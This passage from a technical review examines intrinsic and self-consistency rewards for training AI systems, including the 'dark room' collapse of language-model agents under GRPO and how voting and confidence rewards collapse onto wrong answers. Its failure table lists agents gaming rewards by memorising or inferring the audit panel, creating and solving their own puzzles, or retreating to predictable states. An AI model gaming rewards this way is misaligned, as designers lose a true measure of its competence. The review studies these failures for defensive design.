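| Uniform random choice | 0.376 | 25.0% |
| Random network distillation | 0.371 | 25.1% |
| Each generator in turn | 0.371 | 25.0% |
| Intrinsic Curiosity Module | 0.347 | 17.9% |
| Prediction error | 0.338 | 50.4% |

Random network distillation rewards errors in predicting the output of a fixed random network, and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module rewards errors in predicting learned features of the next observation.

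Prediction error spent half the training on noise, as expected from the noisy-TV argument. Audit progress was more accurate than every other method that didn't know in advance which puzzles were learnable, but it beat random choice by only 0.011. There was little room for a larger gain, since even avoiding noise entirely improved on random choice by only 0.015. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that the lead in accuracy is narrow, and consider the smaller share of noise the more robust result. But audit progress still spent nearly as much of the training on noise as random choice did, and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module spent less but was also less accurate. The experiment is stronger evidence against rewarding prediction error than for a large benefit from audit progress.

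A fixed audit also can't reward discoveries about anything it leaves out. If it contains only balls dropped on Earth, an agent earns nothing for learning why they would fall more slowly on the Moon. An agent that found the bleeding stone would have no reason to investigate it unless the audit contained questions about stones or blood. The total reward is also limited because the loss can't fall below its minimum, so an agent that has learned everything on the audit has no incentive to learn more. The designer can add audits over time, but then the designer decides what is worth understanding, whereas Schmidhuber wanted an agent that keeps finding new subjects for itself.

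### Earning the reward and missing the evidence

An accurate measure of progress may still lead an agent to collect the wrong evidence. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) studies this problem by asking what an agent would learn if it maximised its reward perfectly.

The main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent must choose one of two permanent modes. In inspection mode, the machine immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then its display goes blank. In play mode, the machine doesn't reveal this, but its display keeps showing random digits and colors that follow a rule the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

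Viteri and colleagues consider one policy at least as informative as another if someone could use its records to convincingly imitate the other's, whatever the truth about the alarm. An agent that inspected can imitate the records of play mode by copying the alarm signals and generating the random display from the known rule. An agent that played can't imitate the inspection result, because however long the alarm has been silent, it might still ring later. The agent can only guess, with an error of one half. Inspection is therefore strictly more informative.

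An agent rewarded for surprising observations skips the inspection at every discount rate, because the display surprises it forever. An agent rewarded for rarely seen observations also skips it if it acts for at least 64 steps. Rewarding information gain, the reduction in uncertainty about which world is real, makes the agent inspect whenever later rewards count for less than earlier ones. But if all rewards count equally forever, information gain gives no reason to inspect, because an agent that listens forever eventually becomes practically certain and every policy earns a total of exactly 2 bits.

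The exact reward formula can matter even when the agent is learning about the right thing. In another example, one action reveals four unknown bits at once, while the alternative reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. A reward equal to the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities gives 1.875 for the four bits and 3 for the three. Information gain correctly gives 4 and 3. The expected total information gain depends only on the agent's first and last states of belief, much as signed audit progress depends only on the first and last losses. The total absolute change also depends on the steps between them, so the agent earns more here for learning three bits one at a time than for learning all four at once.

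Viteri and colleagues' result about compression progress itself is much more limited. It concerns a machine with two buttons. On the first press, one button reveals an unknown bit about the world and the other produces a random bit. Every later observation repeats the first, whatever the agent presses. The agent's compressor always finds the shortest description, with no limit on computing time. Its description language, starting state and background information are fixed before anyone decides which button is informative.

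To such a compressor, both buttons produce the same kind of history, a single bit repeated forever. Any policy therefore has the same expected reward whichever way the machine is wired. For any policy that earns the maximum, we can wire the machine so that the button it presses first is the uninformative one. The policy still earns the maximum but never learns the bit.

The theorem shows that, for every such compressor, at least one reward-maximising policy misses the evidence under one of the two wirings. It doesn't show that all reward-maximising policies miss it, or that this happens under both wirings. Viteri and colleagues leave open what happens when the compressor is given the set of possible worlds. This gap matters because information gain succeeds on this machine only if the agent knows how the buttons are wired. The result is therefore weak evidence that compression progress is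 worse than information gain. It does show that a compressor can respond to the regularity of the data without any information about which question the data answer.

Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that always ranks a strictly more informative policy above a less informative one. But no general algorithm can compute it, so it serves better as a standard for judging other rewards than as a reward for training.

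### A dark room for language models

The robot rewarded for its level of compression went to the dark room and stayed there. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) reports that language-model agents do something very similar under a common training method.

Wang trained Qwen3 models on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that the agent carries out with text commands. The agent gets 10 points for completing a task and none for failing. Because successes are rare at first, Wang added a reward at every step for predicting features of the next observation, such as where the agent would be. This reward was 0.1 times the change in prediction accuracy since the previous step. Over a whole task, these rewards can't add up to more than 0.1 points, or 1% of the reward for success.

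In fact they led the agents to fail every task. The 4-billion-parameter model's success rate first rose to 34%, then fell to zero by training step 85. By then the model predicted its observations perfectly, but it used all 50 moves on every task without completing any. The 1.7- and 8-billion-parameter models ended the same way.

The cause was a step in GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose four attempts all fail, with prediction rewards of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07. After this step they become about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. If one attempt in four had succeeded, its 10 points would have become about 1.7. When every attempt fails, a difference of a few hundredths of a point therefore affects training almost as strongly as a real success. Making the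 prediction reward ten times smaller changes nothing, because the division cancels the factor. Wang tried three sizes, and success ended at 1% or less with each. (The software he used compares individual steps instead of whole attempts, which amplifies small differences even more.)

The agent then drifts toward familiar, predictable situations. This makes it fail more often, so more groups consist entirely of failures. The table gives average success rates late in training for the 4-billion-parameter model, all from the same random seed.

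| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 49.5% |
| With the prediction reward | 1.0% |
| With the prediction reward, ignoring groups in which every attempt failed | 39.6% |
| With the prediction reward, without dividing by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| Task reward only, without dividing by the standard deviation | 52.6% |
| With a reward for clipped progress in accuracy | 28.1% |

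Removing the division prevented the collapse, but the agent then did no better than one trained without any prediction reward.

The reward that caused the collapse compares accuracy on two successive observations, so it isn't a progress reward in Schmidhuber's sense, although it resembles one. An agent can earn it by moving to observations that are easier to predict, like the robot that walked from a busy street into a dark room. The reward in the last row is closer to real progress, but Wang clipped it and scored it on the agent's own observations, which are two of the mistakes that Mittal and Gupta warn about. The agent didn't collapse but seemed to do worse than with no extra reward. On a larger final test it reached 32%, compared with an average of 44% for three runs with the task reward only, though the margins of error overlap. Nobody appears to have tried signed progress on a sealed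 audit in this setting.

Nothing Wang tried revived a collapsed agent, including reducing the prediction reward to zero and removing the division afterwards. A warning rule might help designers stop in time by raising an alarm when the agent's choices have become less random, its predictions are at least 95% accurate, and its attempts last at least 95% of the allowed time. On three collapses that Wang had not used to set the rule, it gave 73, 53 and 13 steps of warning, with at most one false alarm among eleven healthy runs. Rewards for agreement can also cause a collapse, but in a different way.

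Wang also trained the model to predict observations through an ordinary training loss instead of a reward. With the same seed, success rose to 69.3%, but it rose more when Wang shuffled the observations (to 76.0%) or replaced them with random words from unrelated subjects (to 73.4%). The improvement apparently came from the additional training, regardless of what the model learned to predict. Anyone who claims that a compression objective improved a system's understanding should also train it on meaningless data for comparison.

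These experiments use one family of models, and most have only one or two seeds. But the effect of the division follows from simple algebra, so it should carry over to other models whenever a small extra reward accounts for most of the differences within a group.

The table lists the failures discussed here, with the signs a designer could look for.

| Failure | Visible sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
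| The agent creates puzzles and reveals the keys | Large, sudden savings with no change on outside data | Score progress on data the agent can't write |
| The agent watches noise | Prediction error stays high and never falls | Reward progress instead of error |
| The agent forgets and relearns | Total reward exceeds the overall fall in audit loss | Keep negative rewards |
| The agent selects easy data | Progress on its own stream far exceeds audit progress | Use a sealed audit |
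| The agent memorises the panel | Panel loss falls while loss on fresh data rises | Never train on the panel; use a large one and replace it |
| The agent learns the panel from its scores | The same gap, growing with the number of queries | Use a larger panel, round the scores or release fewer of them |
| The agent only adjusts its confidence | Loss falls but the answers stay the same | Report accuracy alongside code length |
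| The agent skips the most informative evidence | High reward, but it can't answer questions about actions it didn't take | Specify the possible worlds and reward information about them |
| The agent retreats to a dark room | Near-perfect predictions, failed tasks and attempts that use all the allowed time | Don't divide by the group's standard deviation; stop at the first warning |

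## How to measure self-consistency, and when agreement indicates truth

Most rewards for self-consistency compare only the system's final answers, but a few also take account of its reasoning.

### Agreement among final answers

The simplest is the majority-vote reward that Zuo and colleagues used. For $N$ samples that end in the answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$, the reward for sample $i$ is

$$r_i = \mathbb{1}\Big[a_i = \arg\max_a \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a]\Big],$$

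where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The winning answer earns 1 whether it took 95% of the votes or 17%. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that this discards every minority answer, although the correct answer may be among them.

Rewards based on a majority vote can be mostly correct even when the majority answer is usually wrong. When Zuo and colleagues began training a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards matched those an answer key would have given. The model's mistakes were so scattered that its most frequent answer took only 16.6% of the votes, so most wrong samples differed from the wrong majority answer and correctly earned 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and use it to explain why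 training works on hard problems. The 92% figure is only partly reassuring, because whenever the majority answer is wrong, every sample that earns 1 is also wrong.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, extend the vote to answers in free wording with a method called EMPO. It groups $G$ samples into clusters with the same meaning and rewards each sample by the share of its cluster $c$:

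$$r_i = p(c) = \frac{|c|}{G}.$$

If seven out of ten samples have the same meaning, each of the seven gets a reward of 0.7, and a sample whose meaning no other sample shares gets 0.1. Training on this reward lowers the semantic entropy, $H = -\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$, which is zero when all the samples have the same meaning. To limit gaming of the reward, Zhang, Wu and colleagues skip questions on which the entropy is very high or very low.

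A small language model checks whether two final answers match, without comparing the reasoning behind them. One could cluster whole explanations instead, but it is unclear whether two explanations agree if they reach the same conclusion for different reasons.

Semantic entropy also misses any mistake that the model makes every time. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites an experiment by Tan and colleagues (2025) that used semantic entropy to detect errors. It scored 0.88 on errors that varied from sample to sample, but only 0.46 on errors that every sample repeated, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

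Comparing answers to different wordings of a question can expose some of these errors. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have a model answer a question and a paraphrase of it, and use the majority answer to each version to score the samples for the other. If $a'_{\text{maj}}$ is the majority answer to the paraphrase, a sample for the original question earns

$$r_i = \mathbb{1}[a_i = a'_{\text{maj}}].$$

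An answer that depends on incidental wording gets no reward under this rule. Althoubi cites tests by Ding (2026) in which reordering the options of multiple-choice questions lowered the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%, so part of the original agreement came from the position of the options.

Many mistakes persist when a question is reworded, though. When told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. The wrong answer is just as tempting if the bat is replaced with a racket. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the same model produces the labels for both versions, and that the method depends on paraphrase quality.

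### Certainty, and agreement between reasoning and answer

A training program can also score a single sample by the model's confidence while writing it. The Intuitor method, from Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, uses a measure called self-certainty. For an output of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ possible tokens, it is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\frac{1}{V}\log_2\frac{1/V}{p_t(v)},$$

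where $p_t(v)$ is the model's probability for token $v$ at step $t$. This measures how far the model's probabilities are from an even spread. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a model that gives each a probability of 0.25 scores 0. If it gives one token 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, it scores about 3 bits.

The average covers the whole output, including the reasoning. But it measures confidence regardless of what the reasoning says, and a model may write a familiar falsehood with high confidence. Althoubi even found that, in one 8-billion-parameter model, a high probability for the final answer predicted a correct answer when the model answered directly but a wrong one when it reasoned first.

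*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that two correct programs can look entirely different, so it is hard to tell whether two samples agree. A confidence score avoids this problem because it needs only one sample.

Two other methods check whether the reasoning supports the answer. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CLARITY*, wanted to stop models from contradicting themselves on multiple-choice questions in law and medicine. When they trained a model on legal questions and rewarded only correct answers, the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the final choice rose from 7% to 31%. They therefore had a small language model read the reasoning $c$ and list the options $O(c)$ that it endorses. A response passes the check if

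$$O(c) = a,$$

where $a$ is the set of options in the final answer. Otherwise it receives a penalty. The checker needs no knowledge of law, because it only has to recognise statements such as "option A is correct". For the same reason, it can't detect a false premise that leads neatly to a wrong option.

In *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) cut a model's reasoning off partway and let the model finish it several times, with slight noise added to the accompanying image. If $A$ is the set of different answers that result, the reward is

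$$r = \frac{c}{N}\,(N - |A|),$$

where $c$ sets the weight of the reward. Suppose $N$ is 4 and there are four continuations. If all of them end in option B, the reward is $0.75c$. If they end in B, B, C and D, it is $0.25c$.

Wang, Xu and colleagues assume that correct reasoning always leads to the correct option, while mistaken reasoning leads to different options. An early mistake can break this assumption, because every continuation builds on it. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) makes this point about a related technique that checks a model's answer at successive stages of one line of reasoning. Those answers depend on most of the same reasoning, so when one is wrong, the others tend to be wrong too.

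| Measure | What it scores | Mistakes it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The final answer | Any mistake that most samples share |
| Clusters of meaning (EMPO) | The final answer, in any wording | The same |
| Rewordings (Co-rewarding) | The final answer to two versions of a question | Mistakes that survive rewording |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | Confidence in every token, including the reasoning | Confident mistakes |
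| Reasoning against answer (CLARity) | Whether the reasoning endorses the final answer | Bad reasoning that leads to the answer given |
| Cutting off and resampling | Whether the start of the reasoning settles the answer | Early mistakes |

He et al. also list CoVo, which rewards consistency among intermediate reasoning steps. So part of the explanation can be scored without labels, but none of these measures tests whether the explanation is true of anything outside the model.

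### The early gains

Training on these rewards can work surprisingly well at first. The next table shows accuracy in percent. The EMPO results come from Zhang, Wu and colleagues, the Co-rewarding and majority-vote results from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, and the Intuitor results from Zhao and colleagues. The last column shows the accuracy of the same model trained with an answer key.

| Reward | Model | Test | Before | After | With answer key |
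|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average of five mathematics tests | 30.7 | 48.1 | 46.8 |
| EMPO | Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 32.1 | 50.1 | 54.5 |
| Majority vote | Qwen3-8B-Base | MATH500 | 72.4 | 79.8 | 82.6 |
| Co-rewarding | Qwen3-8B-Base | MATH500 | 72.4 | 81.2 | 82.6 |
| Majority vote | Qwen3-8B-Base | GSM8K | 27.8 | 89.8 | 87.3 |
| Co-rewarding | Qwen3-8B-Base | GSM8K | 27.8 | 93.7 | 87.3 |
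| Intuitor | Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | 67.3 | 79.2 | 82.6 |
| Intuitor | Qwen2.5-3B | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 9.3 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

Training without labels often works nearly as well as training with correct answers, and sometimes better. Intuitor's programming result is striking because Zhao and colleagues trained the model only on mathematics.

Some of these gains probably don't reflect new ability. Before training, Qwen3-8B-Base solved 72.4% of the competition problems in MATH500 but only 27.8% of the much easier grade-school problems in GSM8K. It almost certainly knew the arithmetic already, so most of the improvement on GSM8K must have come from abilities it already had. The EMPO result on MMLU-Pro has a similar explanation, since putting five worked examples in the prompt raised the untrained model's score from 32.1% to 46.8%.

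Zuo and colleagues trained on the test questions without the answers. They report that the gains carried over to other mathematics tests, and that the trained model's individual samples were, on average, more accurate than the original model's majority vote. But the gains depended on the model's prior knowledge. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's accuracy fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%.

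The two methods that check reasoning also reward correct answers, so they need labels. Lin and colleagues report that 58.9% of a 7-billion-parameter model's responses were both correct and consistent with their method, compared with 51.4% after ordinary training. Accuracy alone barely changed, from 61.1% to 61.3%. Wang, Xu and colleagues raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that also reads images, by 7.7 points across six tests with one reinforcement learning algorithm, but by only 0.9 points with GRPO.

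Jin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming tasks by rewarding it for confidence. Its score rose to 16.6% after 30 training steps, compared with 15.4% after 100 steps of training on real test cases. But all the confidence rewards they tested later stopped helping or did harm.

### Condorcet's theorem

The usual reason for expecting a majority to be right comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published a theorem about juries in 1785. Suppose that an odd number $n$ of voters choose between two options, that each is right with probability $p$, and that their errors are independent. The majority is right with probability

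$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $k$ voters are right. For 11 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the terms for 6 to 11 correct votes are 0.221, 0.236, 0.177, 0.089, 0.027 and 0.004, so the majority is right about 75% of the time. With 101 such voters, it is right about 98% of the time, and this probability approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

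The theorem also implies that majority voting reduces accuracy when each voter is wrong more often than right. If each of the 11 voters is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time, and adding voters brings that figure closer to zero. A vote is therefore useful only if we already have some reason to think the voters do better than chance.

With more than two possible answers, the correct one wins the vote if it gets more votes than any other. Voting can therefore select the right answer even when most of a model's samples are wrong, if the mistakes are scattered across different answers.

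### Why samples from one model repeat its mistakes

Each sample from a language model is a separate random draw, which might seem to satisfy Condorcet's condition. But all the draws for one question come from the same probabilities. Taking more of them only gives a better estimate of which answer the model prefers. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves a bound on how quickly this happens. If the model's favourite answer leads the runner-up by a margin $\gamma$ and there are $m$ possible answers, a vote of $K$ samples returns the favourite with probability at least

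$$1 - (m-1)\,e^{-K\gamma^2/2}.$$

Suppose there are five possible answers, and the model gives a wrong one a probability of 0.5 and the correct one 0.3. A vote over 300 samples then returns that wrong answer at least 99% of the time.

Averages over many questions hide this problem. Suppose a model answers yes/no questions with 90% accuracy on half the questions and 30% on the other half, for an average of 60%. Condorcet's formula with $p = 0.6$ predicts that a vote of 11 samples will be right 75% of the time. The vote is actually right almost always on the first half and about 8% of the time on the second, so voting lowers the model's average accuracy from 60% to 54%. More samples would push the average toward 50%, the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is correct.

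Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call this limit the modal ceiling. They separate it from a second limit, which concerns how much the samples tell us about the model's accuracy. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two samples' correctness, $n$ samples are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones for this purpose, and never more than $1/\rho$. In the example $\rho$ is 0.375, so 11 samples are worth about 2.3.

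In practice, voting sometimes lowers accuracy. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compares the vote of 64 samples with a single sample on hard science problems. Althoubi reports that voting reduced accuracy on 57% of the problems for one model and 66% for another. Althoubi also cites measurements by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. Students collected those data without recording the exact model version, so the figure is only a rough guide.

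Reasoning may make a model's wrong answers more likely to match. Althoubi ran Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, which leaves the weights unchanged, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem were identical. On MATH-500, the 8-billion-parameter model's wrong answers matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without. The rate rose in all ten comparisons, across five tests and two model sizes. The models also made fewer mistakes when they reasoned, and the two effects roughly cancelled out, so reasoning did not make voting less useful overall. But when a reasoning model is wrong, agreement among its answers is harder to distinguish from agreement on a correct answer.

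### Coherence and truth in epistemology

Philosophers have asked more generally whether beliefs that fit together are more likely to be true. In *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), Laurence BonJour argued that if a system of beliefs stays coherent for a long time while taking in new observations, the best explanation is that the beliefs correspond to reality. This argument doesn't apply to a model trained only to agree with itself, because it takes in no new observations.

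BonJour used an example from the philosopher C. I. Lewis, in which several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story. They are very unlikely to have all invented the same details, so the story is probably true. BonJour went further, claiming that the witnesses don't need any credibility of their own.

That claim is wrong if independence has its usual meaning in probability theory. Suppose there are 100 equally likely suspects, so the odds that a particular one is guilty are 1 to 99. Each witness who names him multiplies the odds by

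$$\frac{P(\text{named} \mid \text{guilty})}{P(\text{named} \mid \text{innocent})}.$$

If this ratio is 2, ten independent witnesses multiply the odds of guilt by 1,024 and raise its probability from 1% to 91%. If it is 1, the witnesses are no more likely to name him when he is guilty than when he is innocent, and the probability stays at 1% however many of them there are. Copying weakens the evidence almost as much. If nine of the ten witnesses repeat the first, the odds only double and the probability rises to 2%.

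Peter Klein and Ted Warfield made a different objection in 1994, that a set of beliefs can become more coherent without becoming more likely to be true. In their example, a detective believes that Mr. Dunnit had a motive and that several credible witnesses saw him commit the murder, but another credible witness saw him 200 miles away at the time. The detective then learns that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom the last witness must have seen. Her beliefs now fit together much better, but the larger set can't be more probable than the original one, because it requires all the original beliefs to be true and the twin story as well. If the original beliefs had a joint probability of 0.5 and the twin story has a probability of 0.8 given those beliefs, the new set has a probability of 0.4.

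An AI system could improve its self-consistency in the same way, by inventing an extra claim for each contradiction. The objection does less damage to coherence in general, because it compares a smaller set of claims with a larger one. It would be fairer to compare sets of the same size by how probable each becomes once witnesses have reported it.

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann made that comparison in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In their model each claim has its own witness, and the witnesses are independent, equally reliable and better than chance, but not perfect. Let $a_i$ be the probability, before anyone reports, that exactly $i$ of the claims are false. Let $x$ be the probability that a witness reports a claim if it is false, divided by the probability that they report it if it is true. For three claims, the probability that all are true, given the reports, is

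$$\frac{a_0}{a_0 + a_1x + a_2x^2 + a_3x^3}.$$

The table compares two invented stories that are equally probable at the start.

| | Story S | Story T |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims true ($a_0$) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| One false ($a_1$) | 0.10 | 0 |
| Two false ($a_2$) | 0 | 0.50 |
| All false ($a_3$) | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Probability after reports, good witnesses ($x = 0.1$) | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Probability after reports, poor witnesses ($x = 0.5$) | 0.40 | 0.36 |

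T ends up more probable than S when the witnesses are good, but less probable when they are poor. A measure of coherence that depends only on the stories would rank them the same way in both cases, so it would be wrong in one. Bovens and Hartmann proved that, for sets of three or more claims, no such measure can always rank the more probable set higher, even when the sets start out equally probable and their witnesses are equally reliable.

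Erik Olsson reached a similar result in *Against Coherence* (2005) with only two witnesses, who make the same claim independently. Each is either perfectly reliable, with probability $r$, or guesses, and a guesser makes the claim with a probability equal to its initial probability $h$. If $r$ is 0.5, the two reports raise the probability of a claim with $h = 0.1$ to 93%, but that of a claim with $h = 0.3$ to only 89%. The initially less likely claim becomes the more probable one because agreement on something surprising suggests that the witnesses are reliable. If $r$ is 0.1, the order reverses, and the first claim reaches 33% and the second 45%. Olsson concluded that no informative measure of coherence consistently rises with probability in such cases, even though the witnesses are independent and individually credible. Unlike Bovens and Hartmann, he lets the initial probability vary, which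 makes his comparison easier to dispute.

Both theorems allow agreement to count as evidence, and in all these examples it raises the probability of the claims substantially. But how much it does so depends on how reliable the sources are, which can't be determined from their statements. A training program that computes a consistency reward from a model's outputs alone has no information about that reliability.

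### What would make agreement informative

Agreement is good evidence of truth when the sources are independent and each is somewhat reliable on its own. Different models tend to share their mistakes, so polling several models instead of sampling one repeatedly may not provide that independence. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so most of the vote's errors were on questions that some model had answered correctly.

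*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models is worth about two independent votes. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models make more similar errors when they come from the same developer or are more accurate, so using better models may not solve the problem. Enlarging the panel doesn't solve it either. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows, in a simple model of voters with positively correlated errors, that even a very large committee keeps making some mistakes.

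Agreement is more likely to indicate truth when the sources work in different ways. To check the formula for a falling ball, a system could derive it from the law of gravity, simulate the fall in small steps and compare both results with measurements. The derivation and the simulation could still share a mistake, such as the wrong value for gravity, but a mistake in the algebra is unlikely to appear in the measurements too.

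The reliability of the consistency check also has to be measured using outside information. The designer could take a small set of questions with known answers and measure how many times more often correct responses pass the check than wrong ones. This is the ratio that multiplied the odds in the example of the suspects. It may differ between subjects, so a ratio measured on arithmetic questions shouldn't be used for law.

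The designer would also have to repeat the measurement during training, because rewarding consistency can make it almost useless for telling which responses are correct. On the legal questions used by Lin and colleagues, 76.9% of correct responses and 58.4% of wrong ones were consistent with their own reasoning after ordinary training, a ratio of 1.32. After training with the consistency reward, the figures were 96.5% and 91.1%, a ratio of 1.06.

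## Why training on agreement collapses, and how to delay it

When a model is rewarded for agreement, its most common answer gains votes from round to round, whether or not it is correct. He et al. analyse this as sharpening, in which training concentrates probability on the answers the model was already most likely to give, and they derive how fast it happens.

### How one answer takes over

Suppose each round of training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

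$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy before the update. The second term is a penalty for moving away from $\pi_k$, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average extra code length, in natural units instead of bits, if we encode the new policy's outputs with the old policy's probabilities.

The best new policy multiplies the probability of each output by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. The earlier example with outputs A, B and C used the same rule, with $\lambda = 1/\beta$. The majority-vote reward is either 1 or 0, so this raises only the probability of the most frequent answer. If $p$ is the probability of the most frequent answer before the update and $p'$ is its probability afterwards, then

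$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Each idealised update therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.72 when $\beta = 1$. The table starts from a problem where a wrong answer is slightly more common than the correct one.

| Updates | Wrong majority answer | Correct answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% |
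| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% |

If the answer that started at 40% had been correct, accuracy would have risen to 93% by the same arithmetic. The rewards are identical in both cases.

He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability converges to 1. Near convergence, each idealised update multiplies the total probability of all other answers by about $e^{-1/\beta}$, which is 0.37 for $\beta = 1$. Training on the vote doesn't favour better explanations, because the outputs that give the majority answer keep their original proportions. If half of them reached it by sound reasoning and half by guessing, the split is the same after the collapse.

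The proof assumes that the most frequent answer stays the same throughout training and that every real update achieves at least a fixed fraction of what the idealised update would. He et al. tested this on four problems, with 1,024 samples per vote. The most frequent answer never changed. Its share started between 7% and 15%, rose at each of the first ten steps, and reached at least 98.5% by step 50.

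The first assumption is less reliable with the 8 samples they normally used. In the example above, if the other answers all differ, the correct answer wins about 43% of the first votes, with ties settled at random. When the leading answers are close, any of them can therefore win early on, but a large lead is very hard to overturn. The theorem also treats each problem separately, but a model uses the same weights for all problems, so training on one can improve or worsen its answers to another.

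### Early gains and later collapse

He et al. trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 math problems. At first, training with the majority-vote reward matched or beat training with an answer key on three sets of competition problems. As training continued, the reward kept rising, but test accuracy fell, as did the share of rewards that an answer key would have confirmed.

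They repeated the experiment with five rewards based on agreement or confidence, and tuned the sampling temperature (which controls how random the samples are), the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of samples. Nearly all settings eventually made the model worse. The most stable ones lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

He and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable, but another of their experiments makes this less certain. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from worked reasoning, and over 80% of its rewards stayed correct throughout the run. The figure fell to near zero by step 200 for a base model of the same size and family, and by step 40 for a base model from the Llama family. The first model might also have collapsed in a longer run. Even so, what a model can do before training seems to matter more than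 the settings.

One experiment tested whether training corrects mistakes by training the model separately on each of 25 problems and rewarding it for the average log-probability of its own output. Two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong. On the other 22 problems, the model only became more confident in the answer it had started with.

Training on one problem sometimes helped with another. He and colleagues chose six problems on which the reward mostly favoured wrong samples, trained on each separately, and found that the model's answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. These were the same two problems that training on them directly had corrected, so they were unusually easy to correct. The result shows that this transfer can happen, but not how common it is.

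The form of the collapse depends on the reward:

- **Slow decline.** The majority-vote reward and self-certainty lower accuracy gradually, without a collapse during the first pass through the data.
- **Very short answers.** Rewarding the probability of the whole output favours brevity, because that probability is a product with one factor per token. If each token has a probability of 0.9, ten tokens have a joint probability of 0.35 and a hundred have one of 0.00003.
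- **Repetition.** Rewarding low average uncertainty per token encourages padding. If 100 tokens of reasoning take 0.5 bits each, adding 400 repeated tokens at 0.01 bits each reduces the average to about 0.11 bits.

Jin and colleagues' early gains in programming did not last under any of their four confidence rewards. With self-certainty as the reward, accuracy fell from 15.2% around step 50 to 9.3% by step 200. The model became more confident in both correct and incorrect programs, so its confidence became a weaker signal of which programs were correct. Lin and colleagues saw a similar loss when they rewarded consistency between reasoning and answers.

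Later training on labelled data does not always repair the damage. Jin and colleagues trained copies of the self-certainty model from several stages for 40 more steps with real test cases. The copy from step 50 reached 15.1%, about the same as a model trained with test cases from the start (15.4%). The copies from steps 80 and 105 reached only 12.5% and 12.0%. Models trained on two of the other confidence rewards recovered better, reaching over 14% even from step 105. No copy clearly benefited from the earlier confidence training, which at best saved some of the work of writing test cases.

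### Fixed targets and small datasets

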